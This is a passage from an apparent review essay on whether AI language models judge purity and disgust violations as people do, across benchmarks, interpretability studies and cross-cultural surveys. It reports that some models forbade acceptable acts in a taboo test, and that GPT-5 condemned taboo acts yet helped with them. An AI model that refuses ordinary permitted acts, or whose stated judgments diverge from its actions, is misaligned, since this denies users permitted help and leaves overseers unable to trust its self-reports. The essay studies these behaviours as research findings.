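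Harm may also play a weak role because the stories were written to be harmless. A model that accepts this premise should see almost no harm in any of them, and a rating that barely varies can predict little. Royzman's students did not accept the premise, so their beliefs about harm varied and predicted their verdicts well. A weak link between harm ratings and verdicts could therefore mean that a person is judging by feeling, or that a model is reading the stories literally.

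People also don't share a single pattern for a model to match. In the 1993 study, bother matched people's verdicts better than harm did only in the stricter groups. In the four permissive groups, three of them university students, harm matched people's verdicts about other countries in 66% of cases and bother in 55%. The OpenAI models were slightly more lenient than people overall but followed the pattern of the stricter groups. If the literal-reading explanation is wrong, this is evidence against the suspicion that such models simply reproduce the outlook of liberal American students.

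### Condemning an act and then helping with it

The preprint's second study tested GPT-5 in an agentic mode, where a model can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. GPT-5 consistently condemned the taboo acts but often complied with direct requests for help with them. It always refused in a control scenario where the request was openly malicious. The researchers concluded that language models' moral judgments do not reliably limit what they do, especially when an act harms nobody.

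One interpretation is that GPT-5 has learned which sentences people write about eating pets, but its behaviour doesn't depend on them. Another is that GPT-5 follows a reasonable policy, since a person can think an act is wrong and still consider it somebody else's business. In the 1993 interviews, 14% of responses to the harmless stories called the act wrong in any country but opposed stopping or punishing anyone for it. Helping goes further than not interfering, but some jobs require that too. A librarian may fetch a book they consider depraved, and a company might want its model to do the same.

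The malicious request does not help decide between these interpretations. It differed from the taboo requests in the user's intentions and presumably in how much harm would follow, so GPT-5's refusal shows only that it will not help with everything. A better test would compare two acts that the model rates as equally wrong, one harmful and one harmless, with no stated malice in either. Researchers could also ask the model beforehand whether it should help people with harmless acts it disapproves of. If it said yes and then helped, its behaviour would be consistent.

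Research on the inner workings of other models gives some support to a version of the policy interpretation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied four models whose internals can be inspected. The main experiment used OLMo-3, a small model with copies available from many stages of its training. It swapped parts of the model's internal activity between matched requests and measured the effect on the model's moral judgments and refusals. The judgments drew on a broad range of moral content, but the refusals responded to little of that content besides signs of harm.

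The two abilities also developed at different stages, with OLMo-3 acquiring its moral content while learning to predict text and its refusal mechanism almost entirely in post-training. A model trained this way would behave much as GPT-5 did, because it would have learned from text that people condemn eating a pet and from post-training to refuse requests that could hurt someone. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar pattern with concepts, where models had learned more about feelings than they used.

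It is uncertain whether GPT-5 works like this, because OpenAI has not released it for inspection. GPT-OSS, a smaller model that OpenAI has released, also seemed to base its refusals on harm, but Llama drew on broader moral content when it refused. The split between verdicts and actions may therefore depend on how each developer trains its models. The exchange experiment on OLMo-3 used only 42 pairs of requests.

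There is little reason to blame the split on the lack of a body, because a similar split appears in moral dilemmas that don't involve disgust. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models on such dilemmas and graded both their explanations and their choices by how advanced the moral reasoning was. Some models gave advanced justifications for choices that reflected much less advanced reasoning.

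### What this means for Premise 2

Premise 2 is that a model cannot recover the influence of bodily experience from text. The result with the three OpenAI models creates a dilemma for anyone who uses the dog story to defend the wider argument. If verdicts that follow bother more closely than harm are a sign of gut feeling in people, then models have reproduced that sign without bodies, and Premise 2 is false for these stories. If the pattern is not a sign of gut feeling, the result does not count against Premise 2, but Premise 1 loses some of its best-known evidence.

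The usual reply is that the stories are famous. The dog story has been in print since 1993 and the Julie and Mark story for almost as long, and papers often quote them in full and summarize how people respond. A model could have learned from those papers that people condemn the acts, feel bothered by them and struggle to name a victim. It could repeat this without being able to judge a new act of the same kind.

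This is a serious objection to generalizing from the result. It does not make Premise 2 true for the famous acts, because a model that learned the verdicts from psychology papers still learned them from text. A learned verdict may also resemble a human one. If McHugh and his colleagues are right, people too condemn taboo acts largely because they have heard others do so.

Another reason for caution about the models' success is that the ginger experiments suggest nausea contributes little to people's judgment of the dog dinner. A model that doesn't feel nausea would therefore be at little disadvantage in that case.

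*Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) reports that one model, given a less familiar question about reproductive ethics, produced an answer that conflicted with the taboo on conception between immediate family members. The paper suggests that the likely root cause is the models' lack of lived experience and moral sentiment, but it does not test that explanation and concedes that such errors may be rare. Incest is among the most widely condemned acts in human writing, so the model had probably learned the taboo. It may have failed to infer that the people involved were related, which would be a reasoning error rather than a lack of moral feeling.

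A fairer test would use newly written acts that people have already rated for disgust, harm and wrongness, including some that are disgusting but harmless and some that are harmful but not disgusting. The model should rate how bothersome and how wrong each act is in separate conversations, so that it cannot match its second answer to its first. If its bother ratings still predicted its wrongness ratings as well as people's do, memory of the famous stories could not explain the result.

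## Do models judge purity violations less accurately than other wrongs?

To test whether models judge purity violations less accurately than other wrongs, researchers need human ratings of many acts of several kinds, not just single stories such as the dog dinner. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies with people's average ratings and found a correlation of .95. The scenarios included good deeds as well as wrongs ranging from yelling at a server to injuring someone.

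### What a correlation of .95 can hide

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, objected that models might be responding to familiar wording. They changed a few words in each of 30 of the scenarios, so that the sentence looked much the same but meant something different. Cutting off an old man's beard to shame him, for example, became cutting it off to shave him. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded acts from -4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both versions. One of the models, Centaur, is Llama 3.1 further trained on people's answers in psychology experiments.

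| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 (mini version) | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

Some of the fall in the correlations comes from the new sentences. A few are bizarre, such as one about a man who stops his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens. People disagreed more about the new acts than about the originals, which makes the average harder to predict. But this doesn't explain why the models' ratings moved so little when people's ratings moved by more than two points. These four models are now old, and newer ones may follow such changes better.

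One of the 30 acts was a purity violation, in which a morgue employee eats his pizza off a dead body. People rated it -2.82 and GPT-4 rated it -4, the lowest possible score. In the new version, the employee removes a pizza from the body. People rated that -0.44 and GPT-4 rated it -2.52. GPT-4's rating changed more between versions than it usually did, but it rated both versions more harshly than people did. We would expect a model that failed to capture how disgusting the act is to rate it less harshly than people do.

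The original 30 acts were all clearly good or clearly bad. A model can get a very high correlation on such a list just by separating good acts from bad ones, even if it makes large errors about one kind of wrong. The table shows an invented example with ten acts.

| Acts | People's rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Four good deeds | 3 | 3 |
| Four harmful acts | -3 | -3 |
| Two purity violations | -3 | -1 |

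The correlation across the ten acts is .96, even though the model rates every purity violation two points too leniently. Researchers can find such an error only by comparing the ratings separately for each moral domain.

### The Moral Foundations Vignettes

Most of these comparisons use the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of 132 one-sentence stories that psychologists published in 2015. Of these, 116 describe a violation of one moral foundation. In a care story, for example, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel, and in a purity story, an employee eats pizza off a corpse. The other 16 describe harmless breaches of convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon.

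About 30 Americans rated each story from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and both of these examples averaged 3.2. If a model rated the squirrel story 3.5 and the morgue story 2.5, its errors would be +0.3 and -0.7. The average error over all the stories in a domain shows whether the model is too harsh or too lenient there.

Every purity story contains something physically disgusting, because the psychologists wanted to avoid disputes about whether disgust at, say, political corruption is the same emotion as physical disgust. This makes the stories useful for testing whether lacking a body affects models' judgments, but they can't show whether models judge defilement less accurately than greed.

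The human ratings are a weaker standard for judging models than their wide use suggests. The raters were all aged 18 to 40, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, so they do not represent the whole country. The stories and their average ratings have also been public for more than a decade, so they may be in the models' training data.

### Do models rate purity violations too mildly?

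Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the vignettes to 21 models from six companies, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models rated purity, loyalty and authority violations less severely than people did, and care, fairness and liberty violations more severely. They still ranked the domains in roughly the same order as people. The human baseline is not nationally representative, although Kirgis describes it that way, so the gap between the models and American adults in general could be larger or smaller.

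The models' judgments differed most from people's on loyalty. In the loyalty stories, a coach celebrates with the team that has just beaten his own, or a mayor says that a neighbouring town is much better. Judging these acts doesn't require a body, yet the models were further from people here than on corpses and bodily fluids. This is a problem for the idea that models are lenient about purity because they have no body.

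The pattern fits a political explanation better, because American liberals give less weight than conservatives to loyalty, authority and purity. Kirgis also suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers encourage in post-training. The study can't establish whether the differences come from post-training or from the text the models learned from.

Kirgis found that the larger and newer models from most companies were further from the human average than earlier ones. But the shift was mainly towards lower ratings for loyalty and authority and higher ratings for care, fairness and liberty, so it is not good evidence that judgments about purity are getting worse.

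In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) asked models how much they agreed with statements of principle, instead of giving them stories about particular acts. They found no consistent liberal or conservative lean. When told to answer as a person with a given political identity and background, the models gave answers about purity and authority that differed from those of every human group in the comparison.

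However, a model's answers about principles may reveal little about how it judges cases. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about principles and 68 of the vignettes. They did this 200 times per model and treated each valid run (189 for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude) as one participant.

People who endorse purity in the abstract also tend to condemn purity violations more. Questionnaire scores explain 17% to 38% of the variation in people's ratings of the vignettes, depending on the domain. For the models, the figure was at most about 10%, and usually much lower. GPT-4's purity score had almost no relation to its ratings of purity violations (a standardised slope of 0.04). Claude's purity score was somewhat related to its ratings of purity violations (0.26), but more strongly to its ratings of loyalty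 violations (0.42). The Claude runs that endorsed purity seem to have judged most violations more harshly.

Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, but their test measures whether differences between runs of the same model correlate, and those differences may be mostly random. A model with perfectly stable values would also fail the test, because it would answer the same way every time and leave no differences to correlate. The result is more useful as a warning against inferring a model's judgments of particular acts from the principles it endorses. Kirgis's ratings of particular acts are therefore better evidence about accuracy than the questionnaire study.

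### Newer models and forced choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, by asking which of two vignettes described the worse act. They used 42 vignettes, six from each of seven domains, with physical and emotional harm as separate domains. They had the models answer without reasoning first and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer.

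When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the choices, four of the five models ranked purity second or third. The choices of the fifth, Llama 4, did not form a consistent ranking. The table compares the four rankings with the average human ratings of the same 42 stories.

| Domain | Average human rating (0 to 4) | People | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
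| Physical harm | 3.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Purity | 3.13 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Emotional harm | 3.00 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Fairness | 2.97 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Liberty | 2.65 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Authority | 2.50 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked purity exactly where people did. The models' clearest mistakes were ranking emotional harm too low and restrictions on liberty too high, and neither of these has an obvious connection with nausea.

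This doesn't contradict Kirgis, because a choice between two acts shows only which one a model ranks as worse. A model could rank purity second and still rate the acts somewhat more mildly than people do. The two studies also share only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The rankings were much less stable than the averages suggest. Wasson and colleagues repeated every choice with the two stories in the opposite order, which should make no difference. Across five models and six groups of stories, the change of order altered the ranking or the inconsistencies in it in 26 of 30 cases. Purity violations changed position more than violations in any other domain. Grok 4.1 ranked eating pizza off a corpse as the second worst of seven acts with the stories in one order, and as the least bad with the order reversed.

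Grok's ranking almost completely reversed in that case, which suggests that Grok was often choosing by position. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the average rankings are an artefact, since for three of the models they matched none of the separate rankings. That is a good reason not to conclude that the models have a stable view about purity. Averaging over both orders is still a reasonable way to check for a bias against purity, because the effect of position should largely cancel out, and no such bias appeared. Models might be more stable if they could reason before answering.

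### Wrong severity or wrong label?

Models can make two kinds of errors about purity, which benchmarks often combine. A model can condemn an act too much or too little (a severity error), or it can recognise that the act is wrong but assign it to another domain, such as harm (a classification error).

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MM-MoralBench*, built a test with pictures, which they have since updated with newer models. They had GPT-4o write ten variations of each of the 116 moral vignettes, and turned each variation into a computer-generated scene with a speech bubble. Models then did three tasks:

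- say whether the behaviour in the scene is wrong
- choose which moral foundation it violates, if any
- choose what the character should say, from one acceptable line and one immoral line

The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the three tasks, for some of the 27 models.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 91% | 70% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 85% | 69% | 62% |
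| GPT-4o | 82% | 90% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82% | 86% | 63% | 53% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

Sixteen of the 27 models, including all four from OpenAI and Google, did worst on purity out of the six domains. Yan and colleagues contrast this with the original human ratings, in which people rated purity violations the most wrong. But those ratings were nearly equal across the top three domains, at 2.81 for purity, 2.80 for fairness and 2.79 for care.

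People also disagreed more about purity. On average, 89% of them considered a purity violation wrong at all, compared with 94% for care and 97% for fairness. Those who did condemn purity violations must have done so especially strongly. The benchmark counts every violation as wrong, so a model loses marks for giving the same answer as the 11% who didn't consider a purity violation wrong.

Labelling errors could account for much of the low purity score. If GPT-5 did as well on purity as it did overall in judging scenes (77%) and choosing what to say (86%), picking the right label only 28% of the time would bring its purity score down to the actual 64%. Yan and colleagues do not report purity scores for each task separately in their main results, so each task's contribution is uncertain. They do report that models often labelled purity violations as matters of care or fairness, and often called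 them acceptable.

A model that calls a purity violation acceptable disagrees with most people, but it is less clearly mistaken if it calls the violation a harm. Someone might condemn the morgue employee for insulting the dead man's family, and Gray and colleagues argue that people reach such verdicts by perceiving harm. The psychologists who wrote the vignettes also tested whether people saw the intended kind of violation, and revised or dropped stories that failed. People's agreement with the official labels is therefore high partly because of how the stories were chosen.

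Yan and colleagues suggest that purity scores are low because developers concentrate on preventing harm and bias, and because purity often involves sensitive subjects such as sex and religion. Their results give some reason to doubt that the gap is permanent. The difference between care and purity scores shrank from 24 points in GPT-4o to 19 in GPT-5, and from 28 points in Gemini 1.5 Pro to 14 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of Gemini's change came from a slight fall in its care score, but purity scores rose in both families, even though the newer models also lack bodies.

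### Looking for purity inside a model

A model's answers can't show whether it lacks a concept of purity or has one and doesn't use it. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, seven with post-training and seven without. For each model, they took the average activity as it read purity stories and subtracted the average for other stories. The result is a "direction", a pattern of activity that is stronger when the model reads about purity.

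The directions were then tested on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In all seven models without post-training, the directions for purity and the other four foundations picked out the matching posts better than chance. The strongest result was for purity, in a small Qwen model. These models had therefore learned to recognise purity as a subject from text prediction alone.

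Post-training made the direction for purity stand out more clearly in Mistral's model and less clearly in the small Qwen model. This is one way that two developers' models could start with similar knowledge of purity and end up treating it differently.

Yu and colleagues also strengthened or weakened the directions while the models answered a questionnaire about moral principles. Agreement with the matching principles rose or fell accordingly in 68 of 70 cases, so the directions affect the models' answers. But the separation between posts was often modest. The human labels also record what a post is about, not how wrong anyone thinks the behaviour is, so a model could recognise posts about purity perfectly and still misjudge how serious the violations are.

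*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compares models with 251,334 human judgments of everyday situations, sorted into ten categories that include sanctity and degradation. It concludes that models preserve human moral categories only weakly. This conclusion covers all the categories together, so it doesn't show that models judge purity violations less accurately than other wrongs.

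Researchers can also misidentify what an internal pattern responds to. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied phrases that a model has to complete, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". They first searched for internal features that were more active for moral phrases than for neutral ones. In one model, these features responded mostly to the word "morally". Their average activity fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the researchers replaced "morally" with "typically", and rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when they added "morally" to neutral phrases.

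They then tested whether models have separate components for moral judgment. They wrote 227 pairs of phrases about morality, prudence, manners, taste, evidence and plain facts, and five people checked them. In all 14 models studied, the components that most affected moral verdicts contributed the same share to other kinds of judgment, such as whether a remark is rude. The models still had information about which standard was at stake. When asked which standard a phrase involved, they favoured the same one as the human raters 81% to 92% of the time. Removing some of this information weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested this way.

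None of these pairs concerned purity, so the results apply to it only by analogy. The problem with the word "morally" is also unlikely to affect the directions Yu and colleagues found, since the vignettes only describe what someone does. But the purity vignettes can be recognized by their subject matter, because they are full of corpses, sex and bodily waste. Yu and colleagues compared them with other wrongs and with odd but harmless acts, not with disgusting acts that are morally acceptable, such as a nurse cleaning an infected wound. Their purity direction may therefore partly represent disgusting subject matter, whether or not anyone has done anything wrong.

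## Are models' errors about purity larger for non-Western cultures?

Most of the tests so far have compared models with Americans. That is a narrow standard for purity, because societies differ widely in what they consider defiling.

The people Richard Shweder interviewed in Chicago did not share the Brahmin rule that a son must not eat chicken soon after his father's death. The Brahmins worried about harm to the father, but Gray and colleagues point out that they also spoke of polluting the soul and defiling the body. According to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, this "death pollution" lasted ten days, during which the son was also not supposed to cut his hair. Shweder placed such rules under an ethics of divinity, which he distinguished from an ethics of community and an ethics of autonomy, which concerns individual rights.

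Purity rules also cover sex, menstruation and sacred objects. Hindu, Jewish and Muslim traditions restrict, in different ways, what women may do while menstruating, and many religions have rules about who may touch a holy object and in what state. Some purity rules involve things that trigger core disgust, such as corpses. Others, such as the ban on cutting hair, don't, so nobody could infer them from feelings of disgust alone.

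### Purity scores in 19 countries

Psychologists often use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about general principles, to compare countries. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review, reports that answers to the original version from 27 countries did not fit the questionnaire's five foundations.

Atari and colleagues' revised version splits fairness into equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). It has six statements for each of six foundations, and people rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. The purity statements are about:

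- valuing chastity
- admiring people who remain virgins until marriage
- treating the body as a temple
- preferring natural medicines to chemically identical manufactured ones
- feeling uneasy about an acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish
- getting upset at foul language

Half of these items concern sex, and none mentions rotten food, vomit or corpses. A model's errors on this questionnaire are therefore only indirect evidence about nausea.

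Atari and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 3,902 people in 19 countries. The table shows average scores for purity in ten of those countries, with care scores for comparison.

| Country | Purity | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.19 | 4.38 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.98 | 4.24 |
| Nigeria | 3.80 | 4.32 |
| Kenya | 3.58 | 4.20 |
| Russia | 3.25 | 3.96 |
| France | 3.09 | 4.08 |
| Mexico | 2.81 | 3.77 |
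| Japan | 2.63 | 3.03 |
| New Zealand | 2.58 | 3.84 |
| Ireland | 2.51 | 4.01 |

Purity scores rose with a country's cultural distance from the United States (r = .43). Scores on the other five foundations also rose, but the correlations were much weaker (r = .15 to .25). Purity scores also differed widely by religion, averaging 3.94 for Muslims, 3.21 for Christians and 2.45 for people with no religion.

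"Non-Western" is a crude category here, since it includes both Egypt, which had the highest score of the 19 countries on five of the six foundations, and Japan, which had the lowest on five. Some of the gap between countries may also come from how people use rating scales. Egyptians may care more about nearly everything, or they may be more inclined to agree with statements.

Comparing each country's purity score with its average for the other five foundations reduces this problem. Ireland's purity score is about one point below that average, Japan's is only 0.1 below it, and Egypt's almost equals it. The gap between Egypt and Ireland remains but shrinks from 1.7 points to 1.0. Japan no longer looks like Ireland, because Japanese people gave low ratings to the other foundations as well as to purity.

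Purity is also the hardest foundation to compare across countries. For scores to be comparable, people with the same overall concern for purity should answer each question in about the same way, wherever they live. Atari and colleagues found that 39.5% of the statistics that test this for purity differed between countries, well above the usual limit of 25%, while the other five foundations stayed within it. Most of the differences came from Argentina and Chile, and the statement about the body as a temple was the least consistent.

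### Guessing how the average person would answer

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues tested whether models represent such differences accurately by comparing their estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The full study, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026.

Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the researchers adjusted the survey results to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer each question on the revised questionnaire. They asked every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers.

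They measured a model's overall distance from a country as the Euclidean distance, which combines the errors on all six foundations into one number. The table shows an example calculation using Atari and colleagues' scores for Egypt and invented estimates.

| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptians' average | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
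| Invented estimate | 4.48 | 3.06 | 4.27 | 4.32 | 4.28 | 3.49 |
| Error | +0.1 | -0.5 | -0.1 | -0.1 | +0.1 | -0.7 |
| Error squared | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The squared errors add up to 0.78, and the distance is the square root of that, 0.88. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so purity accounts for almost two-thirds of the 0.78. But a model that was 0.88 points too high on care and right about everything else would have the same distance. A large distance for a country therefore doesn't show whether the model misjudged purity there, or whether its estimates were too high or too low.

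Distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about morality overall, and underestimated it for Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Like the other models, GPT-4o was more accurate for Western countries, according to a map from the paper reproduced in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026).

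According to Dolan, the models underestimated purity and equality in most countries, particularly in less Westernised regions, and tended to overestimate care and authority in Western ones. An earlier draft, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, identified care as the value the models most clearly overestimated and purity as the one they most clearly underestimated. These models' errors about purity were therefore larger for non-Western cultures, but their errors about equality followed much the same pattern.

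### What the checks rule out

The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations when questioned in languages other than English. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. English prompts might have led the models to answer like English speakers, but they can't be the main reason for the underestimates.

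The errors might also have come from the questionnaire, so the researchers repeated the comparison with Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that sorts morality into seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family, returning favours and being brave. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, they again found large errors for non-Western populations. This strengthens the evidence that the errors are related to culture. But it weakens the evidence that models have a special problem with purity, because none of the seven kinds of cooperation concerns defilement.

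Tests of Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro make it unlikely that the pattern is limited to OpenAI's models. All three companies are American, but *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that US values persist in Chinese models too, so a developer's location may matter less than expected.

The models also seemed to estimate moral values more accurately for countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. People there may publish more of what they really think, which would give a model better text to learn from. But these countries also tend to be richer and less religious, and many of their people write in English online, so press freedom may not explain the difference in accuracy.

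None of these checks corrects for rating habits. If people in some countries agree more readily with any statement, a model that doesn't account for this will appear to underestimate their moral concern on every questionnaire, in every language. The main survey was also conducted online and may have reached people more educated and globally connected than their compatriots. If such people care less about purity than their compatriots do, the models' true errors are larger than the reported ones.

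The GPT models in the study are now old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and newer models might do much better on the same questions. More recent studies used different tasks, so they don't measure how much this error has shrunk.

### Too little variation between countries

A model could produce the errors about purity without encoding anything specific about Egypt or Nigeria. If it used New Zealand's score of 2.58 for every country, its estimate would be too low for 16 of the other 18 countries that Atari and colleagues studied, by almost nothing for Argentina and by 1.6 points for Egypt. Its largest errors would be for less Western countries.

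A model that used the 19-country average of 3.19 as its starting point would also be a full point too low for Egypt, but 0.7 points too high for Ireland. The GPT models underestimated purity in most countries, which fits a Western starting point better than a global one.

Other researchers have also found that models' answers vary too little between countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) concludes that models tend to understate the differences between cultures, and that their answers match surveys poorly. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the revised questionnaire to six free-to-download models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. He told them to answer as someone from each of the 19 countries, and collected 50 sets of answers for each model and country.

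The smallest Mistral model's answers did not differ significantly between countries on 34 of the 36 questions. The smallest Qwen model, which comes from China, gave significantly different answers on all but two questions, and its answers were the closest to people's overall. Larger models were not always more accurate. The larger Mistral was far more accurate than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen was less accurate than the smaller one.

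The models did worst on Japan, as one would expect if they vary their answers too little, since Japan's scores were the most unusual of the 19. This result fits less well with the idea that models struggle only with societies that care a lot about purity. The models' performance also varied outside the West. One Qwen model's answers were close to those of people in South Africa, and another's were close to those of people in Nigeria.

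Münker's figures are reliable only as a rough ranking. He describes them as average differences from people's answers, but one is 4.3, and answers on a 1-to-5 scale can differ by at most 4. He may have added the differences for several moral foundations together.

Münker suggests that the models did badly partly because they have no bodies, and so lack the experiences that shape moral intuitions. His results don't support this explanation very well, because all six models lack bodies, but by his measure the worst differed from people more than four times as much as the best.

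### Changing the language

Researchers have also asked models for their own moral views in different languages, to see whether those views depend on the language used. These tests do not measure accuracy directly, because a model answering in Arabic may not be describing the views of any Arab country.

Aksoy (2024) gave four models the revised questionnaire in eight languages and found significant variation. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the older questionnaire and found that models gave care relatively high scores in most of the six languages tested, while their scores for purity and the other foundations varied much more by language.

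A model might change its judgment because it reads the story in another language or because it reasons in another language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested these effects separately. It used 847 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese collection, each translated into the other language. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, judged the stories in all four combinations of story and reasoning language, such as an English story with reasoning in Chinese.

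For the Reddit stories, the share of people whom a model blamed changed by an average of 7.2 percentage points when the language of the reasoning changed, and by 3.5 points when the language of the story changed. The results for the Chinese dilemmas were almost identical.

Li and colleagues used five models' ratings of how strongly each moral foundation featured in each story to calculate how much each foundation affected the verdicts. The weight that models gave to purity depended consistently on the language of the story. The language the models reasoned in mainly changed how harsh they were in general.

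This may be because some words suggest defilement more strongly in one language than in the other, so translating a story changes how much purity seems to be at stake. If so, models learn part of what they know about purity from the associations of particular words. But this result is fragile, because when two people checked the purity ratings for 40 difficult cases, agreement ranged from no better than chance to fairly good. The stories also contain little about contamination. Most are about conflicts between people, such as parents who demand a paternity test before they will support their son's pregnant girlfriend.

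Most models judged more leniently in Chinese, but the order of their priorities barely changed between languages (average correlation 0.88). Bilingual people also tend to judge differently in a foreign language, even though they have the same body in either language.

### Knowing taboos and respecting them

Questionnaires about principles leave out most of the particular rules that make purity differ so much between societies. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories. Some are about purity or food, such as the taboo among the Tu people in China against eating horses, mules and donkeys. Others are about etiquette, such as not giving a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful.

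He and colleagues tested models in three ways. They asked directly whether an act was acceptable. They asked about similar but acceptable acts, such as giving a green hat to a Saudi man, to detect models that label too many acts unacceptable. Finally, they asked ordinary-sounding questions that could lead a model to overlook a taboo. One such question might be which style of green hat would suit a Chinese friend. The table shows results for four of the models in English.

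| Model | Knew the taboo when asked directly | Forbade something acceptable | Ignored or endorsed a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 76% | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 20% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 11% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 29% | 82% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than any of the GPT models that Zewail and colleagues tested, could identify most of the taboos and seldom classed anything acceptable as forbidden. But it ignored or endorsed a violation in 87% of its answers to the hidden questions. Models that listed the properties of abstract nouns similarly left out information about feelings that they had learned. The information missing from Gemini's answers is mostly about social rules, so this failure is evidently not specific to bodily experience.

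He and colleagues also found that models ignored taboos more often when the country was culturally closer to the language of the question. A simple lack of text about distant cultures would produce the opposite pattern. The reason might be that people rarely write down taboos for readers who share them. A Chinese writer has no need to warn Chinese readers about the green hat, as a travel guide for foreigners would. Models may therefore lack text that states taboos explicitly, and more ordinary writing from a country might not supply it.

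Some societies' rules survive in writing. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025) used AI models to sort acts that people believed would bring divine punishment into general moral categories. The acts came from lists from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel and from more recent anthropological studies. The researchers wanted to find categories in the lists themselves because theories such as Moral Foundations Theory might miss concerns that matter outside the West.

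The new categories did well when people and other AI models compared them with existing theories, and the paper concludes that models can create and use moral categories about as well as people. This suggests that models can organise unfamiliar taboos when given them in writing. It doesn't show that the models know how seriously Mesopotamians took each taboo, and none of the people who judged the categories were Mesopotamian.

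### Missing text or a missing body?

The larger errors for non-Western countries are hard to explain by models' lack of a body. People everywhere have a stomach and a sense of smell, and a model lacks both no matter which country's answers it is estimating. Suppose that lacking a body lowers a model's estimate of purity by 0.3 points everywhere. If the model's estimate is 0.3 points too low for Ireland and 0.9 too low for Egypt, something else must explain the remaining 0.6 points for Egypt.

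Missing or unrepresentative training text is the obvious possible explanation for larger errors about non-Western cultures. He et al. found that further training on examples about taboos improved both models' knowledge of taboos and their ability to apply it. The training also made the models too restrictive, but adding material based on a survey of people's values in many countries reduced that problem. The models improved without having a body, although the training covered all kinds of taboos, not only those about purity.

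Text may be distorted as well as scarce. Mohammad Atari, who worked on both the revised questionnaire and the study of 48 countries, thinks the errors probably come from cultural biases in the data and from the way developers make chatbots acceptable to users. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* notes that earlier research had not clearly distinguished misrepresentation from a shortage of data, though either would be a problem with the training data.

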